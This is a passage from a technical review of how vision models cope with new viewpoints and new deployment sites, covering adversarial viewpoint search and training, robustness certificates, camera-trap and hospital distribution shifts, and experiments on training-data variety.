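of all directions. The classifier is right from 97% of random directions, but scores zero if the search finds the blind spot and tests only there. A hundred objects with blind spots of this size in different places would give the same two scores.

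Ruan and colleagues found that random search fooled Swin-B, a transformer, 19.9% of the time, while GMVFool with one Gaussian fooled it 74.0% of the time. For ResNet-50, a weaker network, the figures were 64.1% and 92.1%, so views of these objects that fooled it were common even under random search.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, later extended the tests to vision-language models. They used IM3D, a collection of 1,000 virtual objects from 100 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-V+, which contains about 100,000 images of these objects from viewpoints that GMVFool had found. Here are the accuracies of four models, in percent:

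| Model | ImageNet photographs | IM3D, many views | ImageNet-V+, harmful views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 53.4 | 2.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82.0 | 76.2 | 48.5 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-L/14 | 73.9 | 76.4 | 50.1 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14 | 77.4 | 83.8 | 57.9 |

The largest BLIP-2 model did better on many views of the virtual objects than on ImageNet photographs, but was almost 26 points worse on the harmful views. Without the harmful views, the results would have suggested that viewpoint was no problem for it.

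The last column isn't the worst case for these models. GMVFool searched for viewpoints that caused errors in a different network, ViT-B/16, and a search against BLIP-2 would probably find harder ones. ImageNet-V+ also averages over many harmful views of each object instead of taking the worst. The best of 40 models trained on ImageNet still scored only 29.4% on it.

### Training on the harmful views

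Once a program can find harmful viewpoints, it can use them for training. The method VIAT, by Ruan and colleagues, alternates between the search and ordinary training:

min over W of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of {E[L(f_W(R(vᵢ)), yᵢ)] + λH(pᵢ)}

The inner maximisation finds harmful viewpoints for each object i, and the outer minimisation changes the classifier's parameters W to reduce the loss on them. Repeating the search for every object in every training round would take too long, so VIAT searches for all objects once, then updates the viewpoints of only one randomly chosen object per class in each later round. Objects in the same class tend to have similar harmful viewpoints, so about half the time VIAT uses viewpoints from another object of the class, which gives the classifier more varied views to learn from. Training mixes the rendered images with 32 times as many ordinary ImageNet photographs.

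Ruan and colleagues trained on nine objects per class and tested on the tenth. They also compared VIAT with simply adding renderings from the usual views or from random ones. Accuracies are in percent:

| Training images | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, harmful views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, harmful views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
| With usual views | 85.8 | 19.3 | 92.8 | 46.5 |
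| With random views | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| VIAT | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

VIAT greatly improved accuracy on harmful views of new objects and hardly changed accuracy on photographs. Training on random views, which requires no search, produced 38 of VIAT's 54 points of improvement for ViT-B/16 and about half of the improvement for ResNet-50. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on more angles, whether or not they are the worst ones, although Ruan and colleagues stress the limits of random views.

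On ImageNet-V+, VIAT raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 11.8% to 75.5% and that of Swin-B from 24.0% to 79.3%. These gains are weaker evidence than the results on held-out objects, because ImageNet-V+ and VIAT's training set come from the same 1,000 objects. Some of the improvement may come from training on those objects rather than from learning to handle new viewpoints.

The improvement was much smaller on photographs. ResNet-50 went from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, from 51.4% to 52.1% on the drone photographs and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D. In five classes of everyday videos, its accuracy rose by 0.5 to 5.5 points. Harmful views may be rare in these collections, or what the model learned from renderings may not fully carry over to photographs. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they give little reason to expect a gain of 50 points outside the rendered tests.

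### What the ViewRS certificate guarantees

A search that finds no harmful viewpoint may simply have missed it. ViewRS, also by Ruan and colleagues, instead tries to prove that no small camera movement will change an answer. It runs the classifier on many renderings from slightly different viewpoints and averages the results. The averaged, or smoothed, classifier is

g(v) = E[f(R(v + ε))]

where ε is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to the six viewpoint numbers. If the most likely class has probability p_A in this average and the runner-up has p_B, the answer stays the same for every change of viewpoint ξ of size

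‖ξ‖ ≤ (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

The right-hand side is the certified radius, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The more clearly one class wins across the slightly shifted viewpoints, the farther the camera can move with a guarantee that the prediction stays the same. If p_A is 0.9, p_B is 0.1 and σ is 0.1, the radius is 0.128.

The radius is measured in rescaled units. A radius of 0.1 allows a change of 18 degrees in one rotation angle, 7 in another or 3 in the third, provided that nothing else changes. If the viewpoint changes in several ways at once, each change must be smaller. After VIAT, the average radius rose from 0.105 to 0.150 for ResNet-50 and from 0.167 to 0.201 for ViT-B/16. A radius of 0.201 allows a change of about 36 degrees if only the angle with the widest range changes.

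Those figures can't go much higher with the settings that Ruan and colleagues used. They estimated p_A from 1,000 samples and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all the samples agree, the lower confidence limit for p_A is

0.001^(1/1000) = 0.993

which gives a radius of about 0.25, or 44 degrees on the widest angle. A view from the opposite side of the object is therefore out of reach of the certificate, however good the classifier is.

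The 36-degree guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, for one object and for movements around one starting view. It doesn't extend to an ordinary classifier given a single photograph, which has no neighbouring views to average. Since the proof uses the NeRF's images, it doesn't cover errors in the NeRF or a change of lighting. The certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct, so researchers have to check accuracy separately.

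### Views that hide the shape

Some viewpoints are hard because the picture lacks the information needed to identify the object. A pencil seen end-on, for example, looks like little more than a small disc. A viewpoint that happens to hide an object's three-dimensional shape in this way is called an accidental viewpoint.

The picture can also change quickly near such a viewpoint. For a thin pencil of length L at a fixed, large distance, the visible length is roughly

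L sin α

where α is the angle between the pencil and the line of sight. As α goes from 5 to 15 degrees, the visible length triples, from 9% to 26% of L. Between 80 and 90 degrees, it changes by less than 2% of L.

In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of instability in nine large pretrained vision models. They called a viewpoint unstable if a small change of angle caused a large change in the features that a model computed. The features alone were enough to distinguish stable viewpoints from accidental ones and from views unlike the training data. The models represented accidental viewpoints consistently but differed on the unfamiliar ones, and sometimes mistook an object for something with a similar outline. The instability also affected 3D shape reconstruction and answers to questions about images.

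An accidental view can be hard for people too. Ollikka and colleagues' participants often misidentified images of a corkscrew and a violin with their long axes pointing towards the viewer after 40 milliseconds. Abbas and Deny expected a person to make the same mistake as EfficientNet when a hammerhead shark's head was out of sight. A worst-case search may select such views because they cause high losses. A low worst-case score is therefore stronger evidence of a fault in the model if people can recognise the objects in the same pictures.

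### Marking out an object from another angle

In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested how steady a model's features remain as the camera moves. They used segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to an object rather than giving one answer for the whole image. They sorted photographs of 15 classes, including sofas, toy cows and toilets, by angle in steps of 15 degrees from 0 to 90.

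Seven pretrained models turned patches of these photographs into features without any further training. For some angles, the program stored the features along with labels saying what each patch showed. When it met a photograph from another angle, it compared each patch with the 30 most similar stored patches and combined their labels. The score for a class is

IoU = pixels in both outlines / pixels in either outline

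where one outline is the prediction and the other is the correct answer. In the easiest setting, the program had stored views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. In the hardest, it had only the view at 0 and had to segment the others up to 90. The scores are averages over the 15 classes and the background:

| Model | Easiest | Hardest | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 96% |
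| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 95% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 93% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 88% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 85% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 77% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 69% |

The DINO models learn from unlabelled images, partly by learning to produce similar features for differently altered copies of the same image. Lilova and colleagues suggest that this makes the features change less when the camera moves. DINOv3 was best in every setting, but CLIP, which learns from captioned images, overtook the original DINO in the hardest setting, so the training objective can't be the whole explanation. The models also differ in the amount and type of training data.

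Scores fell fastest over the first changes of angle and then levelled off. Only TIPS lost more than a tenth of its original score in a single 15-degree step. These losses are mild compared with those on the rendered objects, but the test stops at 90 degrees, and every average is raised by the easy background class.

### Judging how far an object has turned

Recognising a mug from any side and judging how far it has turned are different abilities. Ruan and colleagues define viewpoint invariance as giving the same answer for every pair of views:

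f(R(v₁)) = f(R(v₂))

A perfect classifier by this definition would output "mug" from every angle, so its output would not indicate the angle. But a robot reaching for the handle needs to detect which way the handle points.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested this second ability with OR-Bench, a set of 2,109 questions about turntable photographs of 73 products. Each product has 72 views at steps of 5 degrees, so the correct angles are known exactly. For two views at angles a₁ and a₂, the size of the turn is

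θ = min(|a₁ − a₂|, 360° − |a₁ − a₂|)

They tested 12 vision-language models, including GPT-5.4, and collected human answers for comparison. Scores for six of the eight tasks are in percent:

| Task | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 87.8 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 37.9 | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| Small, medium or large turn? | 40.5 | 53.1 | 88.9 |
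| Choose the exact angle | 21.7 | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| Find a named view, such as the front | 54.4 | 75.9 | 100 |
| Choose the view after a given turn | 29.8 | 37.5 | 87.2 |

Noticing that an object has turned may require little understanding of three dimensions, since two turntable pictures from the same angle are almost identical. When the models had to judge the size of the turn, they did little better than the 33.3% expected from guessing among three answers. People also found exact angles hard, but their errors were usually small, such as answering 45 degrees for 30.

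Wang and colleagues examined three open models closely and found that 91.8% to 99.6% of their multiple-choice answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees, although the correct answers were spread evenly over nine angles. The preference remained when they removed the pictures, so much of it comes from the text side of the models. The models could tell whether there was a turn, but they usually answered 90 degrees for a turn of any size. A model that always answered this way would get two of the nine angles right and score 22.2%, which is exactly what four of the 12 models scored.

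The models held some information about the angle. Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal features, to sort turns into small, medium and large. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers, although both relied on the same internal state. The probe was hardly better than the models at estimating exact angles, so much of the finer detail was missing or hard to extract.

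They then trained a small decoder to read the approximate turn from a model's visual features and add it to the question as text. This raised the average score across all eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points in three models, without changing the models.

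## How much accuracy is lost when the whole place changes?

When a vision system moves to a new place, the viewpoint, background, lighting and mix of objects usually change together. Researchers have measured the combined loss of accuracy with wildlife cameras, in hospitals and across countries.

### Camera traps at familiar and new sites

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 photographs from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. The background at each site hardly changed, and no photographer chose the pictures. All the sites were in one region, so they had much the same species.

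Nine sites were set aside for testing and one for deciding when to stop training. The network trained on pictures taken on even days at the other ten sites, and the test for familiar sites used pictures taken there on odd days. Splitting the record at a single date instead might have put one season in the training set and another in the test.

The network, already pretrained on ImageNet, had to name the animal from 15 classes. These are its error rates, in percent:

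| Input | Familiar sites | New sites | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 | 22.0 points |
| Only the box around the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 | 11.4 points |

Cropping made the network much more accurate at both old and new sites, but barely reduced the effect of the new site on the odds of a correct answer. Moving to new sites divided those odds by 3.0 for whole images and by 2.7 for crops. Cropping did halve the loss in percentage points, but this may not mean that the background caused about half of the loss. A crop still contains the light on the animal, the blur, the camera's angle and some vegetation.

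Finding the animals was less of a problem than naming them. A detector's average precision fell from 77.1 at familiar sites to 70.2 at new ones. The camera takes a burst of up to five frames each time it is triggered, and when the detector could rely on its most confident frame in each burst, its average precision was 84.8 at familiar sites and 84.1 at new ones.

Beery and colleagues also checked whether a different mix of species explained the drop, and found that the overall mix was similar at the familiar and new sites. Training on more pictures from the same places helped only a little. Accuracy on crops from new sites rose from 80.6% with a quarter of the training images to 83.4% with all of them.

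The new sites might simply be harder. One way to check is to test a model trained at neither group of sites. *CATALOG* (2024) reports such a test of WildCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti. WildCLIP scored 40.4% at the familiar sites and 38.9% at the new ones, so the difference in difficulty was probably small. A CLIP-based classifier trained at the familiar sites scored 77.6% there and 71.9% at the new ones. It lost much less accuracy than the 2018 network, but it was less accurate at the familiar sites than that network was on cropped images.

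### Have newer models closed the gap?

Twenty cameras are few. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, included a larger test called iWildCam, with 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps and 182 species. More than 200 of the cameras are in the training set, and the test uses different ones. The score is macro F1, which starts from two quantities for each species. Precision P is the share of the model's "leopard" answers that are leopards, and recall R is the share of leopards that it finds. Then

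F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the plain average over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

The F1 score can fall when an animal appears less often, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Suppose a model finds 90% of leopards and mislabels 1% of other pictures as leopards. If leopards make up 10% of the pictures, precision is 91% and F1 is 0.90. If they make up 1%, precision drops to 48% and F1 to 0.62.

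Koh and colleagues' ordinarily trained network scored 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. *AutoFT* (2024) lists later results, some of which appear here below that first one:

| Method | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ResNet (2020) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Ordinary training, PNASNet | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| Ordinary training, large transformer | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
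| FLYP, large CLIP model | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |
| AutoFT, large CLIP model | 63.5 | 52.0 | 11.5 |

The best of these models scores higher on new cameras than the 2020 network did on familiar ones, but the gap between familiar and new cameras has shrunk much less than the scores have risen. AutoFT had extra help from up to 1,000 labelled pictures, taken by cameras in neither the training set nor the test set. It searches for the combination of training penalties that works best on those pictures.

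*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares methods on a smaller CLIP model and reports a best result of 49.6 at familiar cameras and 38.1 at new ones. Without any training on iWildCam, the same model scored 8.7 at familiar cameras and 11.0 at new ones. This suggests the new cameras aren't harder in themselves, though such low scores are only a rough guide to difficulty.

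### New countries, and the choice of scoring rule

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared four models on photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. The most accurate, DeepFaune-SSA, finds animals with a general detector, then identifies each one with a classifier trained on African species. It named the species correctly in 90.1% of images, although the classifier was not trained on any of the three datasets. Its accuracy was between 89% and 92% in each of the desert, savanna and woodland habitats.

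Two models that find and name animals in a single step scored 55.6% and 54.7% after training on the same regional data. They detected no animal in about a quarter of the images. This supports separating the two steps, but DeepFaune-SSA also drew on much broader training data than the regional set. Its general detector was trained on millions of images from many projects, and its classifier was built on a large pretrained model.

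The fourth model, SpeciesNet, covers more than 2,000 labels worldwide and scored 53.0%. It gives a broader label when its confidence is low, and Fergus counted these answers as wrong because "bovidae family" would not trigger an alert about buffalo. The broader label was correct in 31.7% of images, so SpeciesNet would score about 85% if it only had to identify the right animal group.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports a similar comparison in Britain. When only exact species matches counted, the regional model DeepFaune-UK scored 88.8% and the European DeepFaune scored 56.5%. Under a like-for-like rule, their macro F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.850 and 0.855. Much of the apparent loss in a new country can therefore come from mismatched lists of labels.

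A model with high average accuracy can still do poorly at particular sites. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model for recognising living things, on images from 546 camera traps without training it on those sites. They gave it a list of the species to expect at each one. Accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 sites but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others. Sites also change with the seasons, so even a fixed camera can produce a distribution shift.

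### When a model learns the hospital

Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and ways of preparing samples. Koh and colleagues cite a chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues (2018) as evidence that accuracy can fall when a model moves to another hospital.

A model can score well on X-rays from several hospitals by recognising where each one was taken. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 400 of A's and 20 of B's. A model that recognises only the typical marks of A's scanner gives all of A's X-rays one risk score and all of B's a lower one. If someone picks one sick and one healthy patient at random from the combined set, the model ranks the sick patient higher 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring each hospital separately exposes this shortcut, because within either hospital the model gets 50%, the same as guessing. Adding hospitals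 to the training set doesn't remove the shortcut if the disease is more common in some than in others.

A network can also make more errors at a new hospital even when the disease is equally common everywhere. In the Camelyon17 task in WILDS, a model classifies small squares cut from microscope images of lymph nodes by whether they contain tumour. Half of them do, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. An ordinarily trained network was right 93.2% of the time on new images from its training hospitals and 70.3% of the time on images from another hospital. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies differences in staining, the dyeing of the tissue, as the main source of variation between hospitals. A network that has learned to associate a certain shade of purple with tumour will make mistakes on images from a laboratory that stains everything darker.

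The 70.3% is no longer typical. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a web page that collects published scores, lists four methods from 2024 that score between 92% and 95%. One of them is ordinary training with altered copies of the training images, where the alterations are tailored to this task. A known and fairly simple difference such as dye colour seems much easier to handle than the many differences between two camera traps.

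### Other countries, other objects

WILDS also includes two tests across regions of the world. In GlobalWheat, a detector finds wheat heads in photographs from countries absent from its training data. It scored 49.6%, against 63.3% when some images from the test countries replaced part of the training set. In FMoW, a model identifies the use of land or buildings in satellite pictures, and its score is its accuracy in the region where it is least accurate. After training on pictures from before 2013, it scored 32.3% on pictures from 2016 or later, against 48.6% when its training data included some of the later pictures.

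Both comparisons keep the test images fixed and change only the training data, so harder images can't explain the losses. In FMoW, the differences between regions appeared only when the images also came from a later period.

Everyday photographs raise the same concern. Koh and colleagues cite findings that public image collections over-represent the United States and Europe, which lowers performance in the developing world. Household objects may themselves differ from place to place, along with their surroundings. A stove may be a gas hob in one home and a clay hearth in another, and a model trained only on hobs could fail to recognise the hearth even if it ignored the background perfectly.

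### Do special training methods help?

Several methods use the fact that training images come from different places. CORAL penalises differences between places in the mean and spread of the network's internal features. IRM, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, penalises features that would need a different final classifier in each place. Koh and colleagues compared both, and group DRO, with ordinary training. The scores are for new cameras, the new hospital and the worst region in later years:

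| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.0 | 70.3 | 32.3 |
| CORAL | 32.8 | 59.5 | 31.7 |
| IRM | 15.1 | 64.2 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | 23.9 | 68.4 | 30.8 |

Only CORAL on iWildCam scored higher, by 1.8 points. The ranking of methods on Camelyon17 is unreliable, because repeated training runs of the same method typically differed by 6 to 8 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had reached a similar conclusion with DomainBed, a set of tests that includes shifts such as from photographs to cartoons. When they tuned every method equally, the specialised ones did not clearly beat ordinary training. Equal tuning matters because a researcher who tries 100 settings for a new method and one for the old method will probably find an improvement even if the new idea adds nothing.

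The two studies reached different conclusions about how to choose settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results in new domains by choosing the settings that did best on held-out images from the training domains. Koh and colleagues found that choosing with images from a further set of unfamiliar places worked as well or better. They suggest that WILDS may differ because it has many more domains, which also resemble one another more. *AutoFT* supports the second finding on iWildCam, where settings chosen with images from unfamiliar cameras scored 38.3 at the test cameras and those chosen with images from familiar cameras scored 35.8. Neither method is fully reliable, since *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance on iWildCam.

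*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* reports that many methods that train on extra unlabelled pictures did about as well as ordinary training on labelled pictures alone, or worse.

These findings concern particular methods, and most of them predate today's large pretrained models. In the 2026 comparison on the smaller CLIP model, ordinary further training scored 35.6 at new iWildCam cameras, while the specialised methods scored between 29.2 and 38.1. The best method's gain of 2.5 points is modest beside the standard deviation of 1.6 between its own runs. Switching to a larger pretrained model has usually helped more.

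### Do accuracy at old and new places rise together?

The models in the table that did better at familiar iWildCam cameras also did better at new ones. This pattern is the main finding of *Accuracy on the Line*, which reports it in many tests, including iWildCam and FMoW, though the relation was weaker on Camelyon17. Where the pattern holds, a developer without labelled pictures from the new place can still reasonably guess which of two models will do better there.

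The relation is less dependable between models that are close in accuracy. In one *AutoFT* comparison, FLYP scored 52.2 at familiar cameras and 35.6 at new ones, while AutoFT scored 51.0 and 38.3. Choosing the method with the higher score at familiar cameras would have meant choosing the one that did worse at new cameras. CLIP without further training is also an exception, since it does slightly better at new cameras than at familiar ones.

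An average over a whole new place can also hide a group of pictures on which the model with the higher average does worse. Suppose that the background is a helpful clue in 90% of the new pictures and misleading in the other 10%. A new model relies more on the background, which raises its accuracy on the first group from 80% to 90% but lowers it on the second from 60% to 50%. The average rises from 78% to 86%, so the new model looks better, although it is worse on the pictures that test whether it recognises the object.

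### Why the cause usually stays unknown

Koh and colleagues note that camera traps differ in illumination, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and the relative frequency of the animals. No two pictures show the same animal with only one of these factors changed, so a drop from 47.0 to 31.0 could have many explanations, including an interaction between factors.

Researchers can narrow down the possible causes with further comparisons, as Beery and colleagues did with crops and species counts. But cropping removes vegetation, clutter and the need to find the animal all at once. To attribute a share of the loss to the background, researchers would need composite images that place the same animals at familiar and new sites.

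The WILDS results also can't show how often performance falls in a new place, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops. They left out others in which performance hardly fell, including one on recognising objects in images taken from cars in different locations.

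## Does training data that covers the test conditions close the gap?

A developer whose wildlife classifier fails at a new site can collect more training photographs from the old sites, from many other sites, or from the new site itself. These options work for different reasons, and each needs its own comparison to show that it works.

### Quantity, variety and matching

Researchers can measure the effect of quantity by changing the number of images while keeping the mix of conditions the same. When Beery and colleagues did this with their camera-trap images, adding more from the same places helped only a little at new places.

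To measure the effect of variety, researchers keep the number of training images fixed and draw them from more conditions, always leaving out the test condition. For example, they might train one network on 10,000 photographs from a single camera and another on 1,000 from each of ten cameras. If each of the ten cameras supplied 10,000 photographs, any improvement could be due to either variety or quantity.

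Researchers can measure the effect of matched training data by replacing some training images with images from the test conditions, while keeping the total number the same. The wheat test by Koh and colleagues works this way.

A model trained on matched data is also a useful reference for judging the benefit of variety. If all the models train on the same number of images and take the same test, then

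share of the gap closed = (a_varied − a_narrow) / (a_matched − a_narrow)

We need a matched model's score to tell how much of the gap varied training has closed. Suppose a narrowly trained model scores 50%, a model with varied training 65% and a matched model 80%. Varied training has then closed half of the gap. If the matched model scored only 67%, varied training would have closed 88% of the gap, and most of the remaining errors would come from images that are hard even for a model trained on the test conditions.

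It also matters whether the training data includes the test angle only with other objects, the test object only at other angles, or the test object at the test angle.

### Familiar vehicles at familiar angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) studied held-out combinations of object and viewing angle in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*. One of their datasets, iLab, contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. The photographs show six types of vehicle from six directions, which gives 36 combinations.

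The team held out six cells, one in every row and one in every column, so training still included every vehicle and every direction but not those six pairings. They built training sets from increasing numbers of the other 30 cells, always with the same number in every row and column. Every training set had 70,000 images, so one with 18 cells had about 3,900 images per cell and one with all 30 had about 2,300.

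The networks were trained from scratch to classify both the vehicle and the direction. The main score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so a network that classifies 90% of the vehicles and 40% of the directions correctly scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%.

Accuracy on the six unseen pairings improved substantially as the number of combinations rose. Accuracy on new pictures of the trained pairings fell slightly, presumably because the same number of images covered more combinations. The team found the same pattern in other datasets, including Biased-Cars, which contains realistic renderings of five car models in city streets.

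A larger set of combinations is also more likely to include an angle close to the held-out one, which could explain the improvement without any benefit from variety. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the angles closest to the held-out ones and then added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the unseen combinations still rose.

Part of the gain may come from weakening a spurious correlation. If each vehicle appears at k of the six angles, and each angle with k of the six vehicles, the angle provides

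log₂(6 / k) bits

of information about the vehicle. With k = 1 this is 2.6 bits, enough to identify the vehicle from the angle alone. It falls to 1 bit with k = 3 and 0.26 bits with k = 5, so a network gains less and less from using the angle as a cue.

### Why two networks did better than one

Madan and colleagues also compared two designs. In the shared design, one network computes features for both tasks and splits only at the end, into one branch for the vehicle and another for the angle. In the separate design, each task has its own network.

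The shared design did as well or slightly better on trained combinations, but the separate design did much better on unseen ones. Network size doesn't explain the separate design's advantage, since two narrow separate networks still beat a shared network with eight times as many neurons. Accuracy on unseen combinations also fell steadily as the split between the tasks moved later in the network, so that they shared more layers.

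The proposed explanation concerns individual neurons, the units that each produce a number in response to an image. Madan and colleagues averaged each neuron's response within every cell of the grid and put the averages on a scale from 0 to 1. For a neuron that responds mainly to one category, let â be its average response to that category and ā its average response to the others. Its selectivity is

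S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

Its invariance to viewpoint depends on how much its response to the preferred category varies from angle to angle:

I = 1 − (highest response − lowest response)

The specialisation score combines the two:

Γ = √(S × I)

Suppose a neuron's response to one car model averages 0.9 and ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 across angles, while its response to the other models averages 0.1. Then S, I and Γ are all 0.8. If its response to the preferred model instead averages 0.6 and ranges from 0.2 to 1.0, S falls only to 0.71, but I falls to 0.2 and Γ to 0.38. That neuron would help little at angles where it hardly responds.

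A neuron can't be both selective for category and invariant to it. The shared networks therefore tended to divide their neurons about equally between the two tasks, but these neurons were less specialised than those in the separate networks. Specialisation and accuracy on unseen combinations both rose with the number of training combinations. This supports the explanation but is only a correlation, since something else about the separate networks might increase both.

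The architecture can also supply some of the invariance. In a version of MNIST with digits in nine positions, removing the step that averages features across the image reduced digit recognition to chance on unseen pairings of digit and position.

### Varying light, materials and camera height

The turntable experiment varied one property of the scene. Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) built rendered versions of 1,288 scanned rooms to compare several properties in *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*. Their premise was that a child sees few rooms, but from many positions and in changing light, whereas a web collection usually has one photograph of each place.

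They rendered the rooms with five separate sets of lighting, five sets of materials and five ranges of camera height. For example, they divided 250 kinds of wood, fabric, tile and metal into five groups of 50. They then trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on images from one to four of the sets and tested it on the fifth. The number of training images was always the same.

The team repeated the experiment with the iLab vehicles. Here are the accuracies on the unseen set, in percent:

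| Factor | Rooms, one training set | Rooms, four sets | Vehicles, one set | Vehicles, four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85 | 94 | 93 | 100 |
| Materials | 64 | 89 | 36 | 96 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 73 | 46 | 75 |

More varied training data helped with every factor, most of all with materials and much less reliably with viewpoint. The 96% for the vehicles is weaker evidence than the 89% for the rooms, because the new materials on the vehicles were imitated with style transfer, which repaints a photograph with the colours and textures of another image. In the rooms, networks trained on four ranges of camera height still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong on a fifth. To find out how many of these errors come from the unfamiliar height, one would need the score of a network trained on the fifth range as well.

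Accuracy also depended on which factor the training data varied. It was highest when training varied the same factor as the test, and in most cases at least 10% lower when training varied a different one. When the test varies camera height, training under many kinds of light is therefore a poor substitute for training at many camera heights.

Altering existing images didn't replace real variety either. One group of networks trained on a single set of images with random changes in rotation, size and contrast. This gave them up to 50 times as many distinct images as networks trained on four sets, but they did worse on new lighting and new materials.

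### Did the surroundings help too?

Madan and colleagues also tested the effect of scene context. Their network, HDNet, sees a crop of the object and the whole room, so it can use the table beside a chair as a clue. To reduce the context, they blurred the room in training and testing but left the crop sharp. With the strongest blur, accuracy fell from 98% to 94% for new lighting, from 94% to 83% for new materials and from 83% to 76% for new viewpoints.

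A second comparison, which adds a context stream to ResNet-18, is harder to interpret. The stream appears to raise accuracy from 85% to 95% for lighting, from 64% to 83% for materials and from 63% to 72% for viewpoint. The paper describes all these networks as trained on four sets. But the scores without the stream match those it reports elsewhere for training on one set, and its scores for four sets are 94%, 89% and 73%. Compared with these, adding the stream raises accuracy by one point for lighting but lowers it by six for materials and one for viewpoint. The blurring experiment avoids this problem because it compares HDNet with itself.

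All the sets come from the same collection of rooms, and only the chosen factor changes, so the furniture around an object remains a good clue to what it is. These conditions favour the use of context, which can mislead a model when, for example, a cow appears on a beach.

Finally, the team trained networks only on renderings and tested them on 350 photographs from the original scans. HDNet was right 69% of the time, and the best method without varied training and context was right 51% of the time. The standard error of each score is about 2.5 points, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. However, the photographs show rooms that the team had reconstructed for the renderings, so the test measures how well the networks generalise from renderings to photographs more than how well they generalise to unfamiliar rooms.

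### Covering more of the viewing sphere

Luo and Müller (2025), in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, concentrated on viewpoint. They rendered 1,544 virtual objects from 32 categories in four scenes and made four training sets of about 185,000 images each. The sets differed only in how far the camera could move around the object. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on each:

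| Training viewpoints | Share of the two angle ranges covered | Accuracy on views outside the limited ranges |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed view | Almost none | 15.6% |
| Narrow range | 12% | 28.9% |
| Wider range | 36% | 62.2% |
| All views | 100% | 90.3% |

The last score can serve as the matched reference, but it doesn't measure generalisation to new viewpoints, because that network was trained on all views. By the formula above, the narrow range closed 18% of the gap between the fixed view and full coverage, and the wider range closed 62%. As in the turntable experiment, variety slightly lowered accuracy on familiar views, from 99.3% for the fixed-view network to 93.0% for the one trained on all views.

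The test probably uses the training objects, seen from other angles, because a score of 99.3% would be surprising for new objects after training from scratch on about 48 objects per category. If so, the results show how well networks recognise a known mug from a new angle, which is easier than recognising a new mug from a new angle. Ruan and colleagues tested the harder case by evaluating VIAT on held-out objects, and training on random views brought a large gain there too.

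Luo and Müller also conclude that varied viewpoints make a network more robust to corrupted images, such as blurred ones, but their figures don't clearly support this. With mild corruption, the network trained on all views scored 34.4% on views new to the fixed-view network, compared with 7.6% for the fixed-view network itself. But on each network's familiar views, the fixed-view network did better, scoring 62.7% against 37.1%. It kept about 63% of its uncorrupted accuracy on familiar views and 49% on new ones, while the other network kept 40% and 38%. The network trained on all views therefore did better on new views because it could handle the angles, even though it lost a larger share of its accuracy to corruption.

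### Removing the pictures that resemble the test

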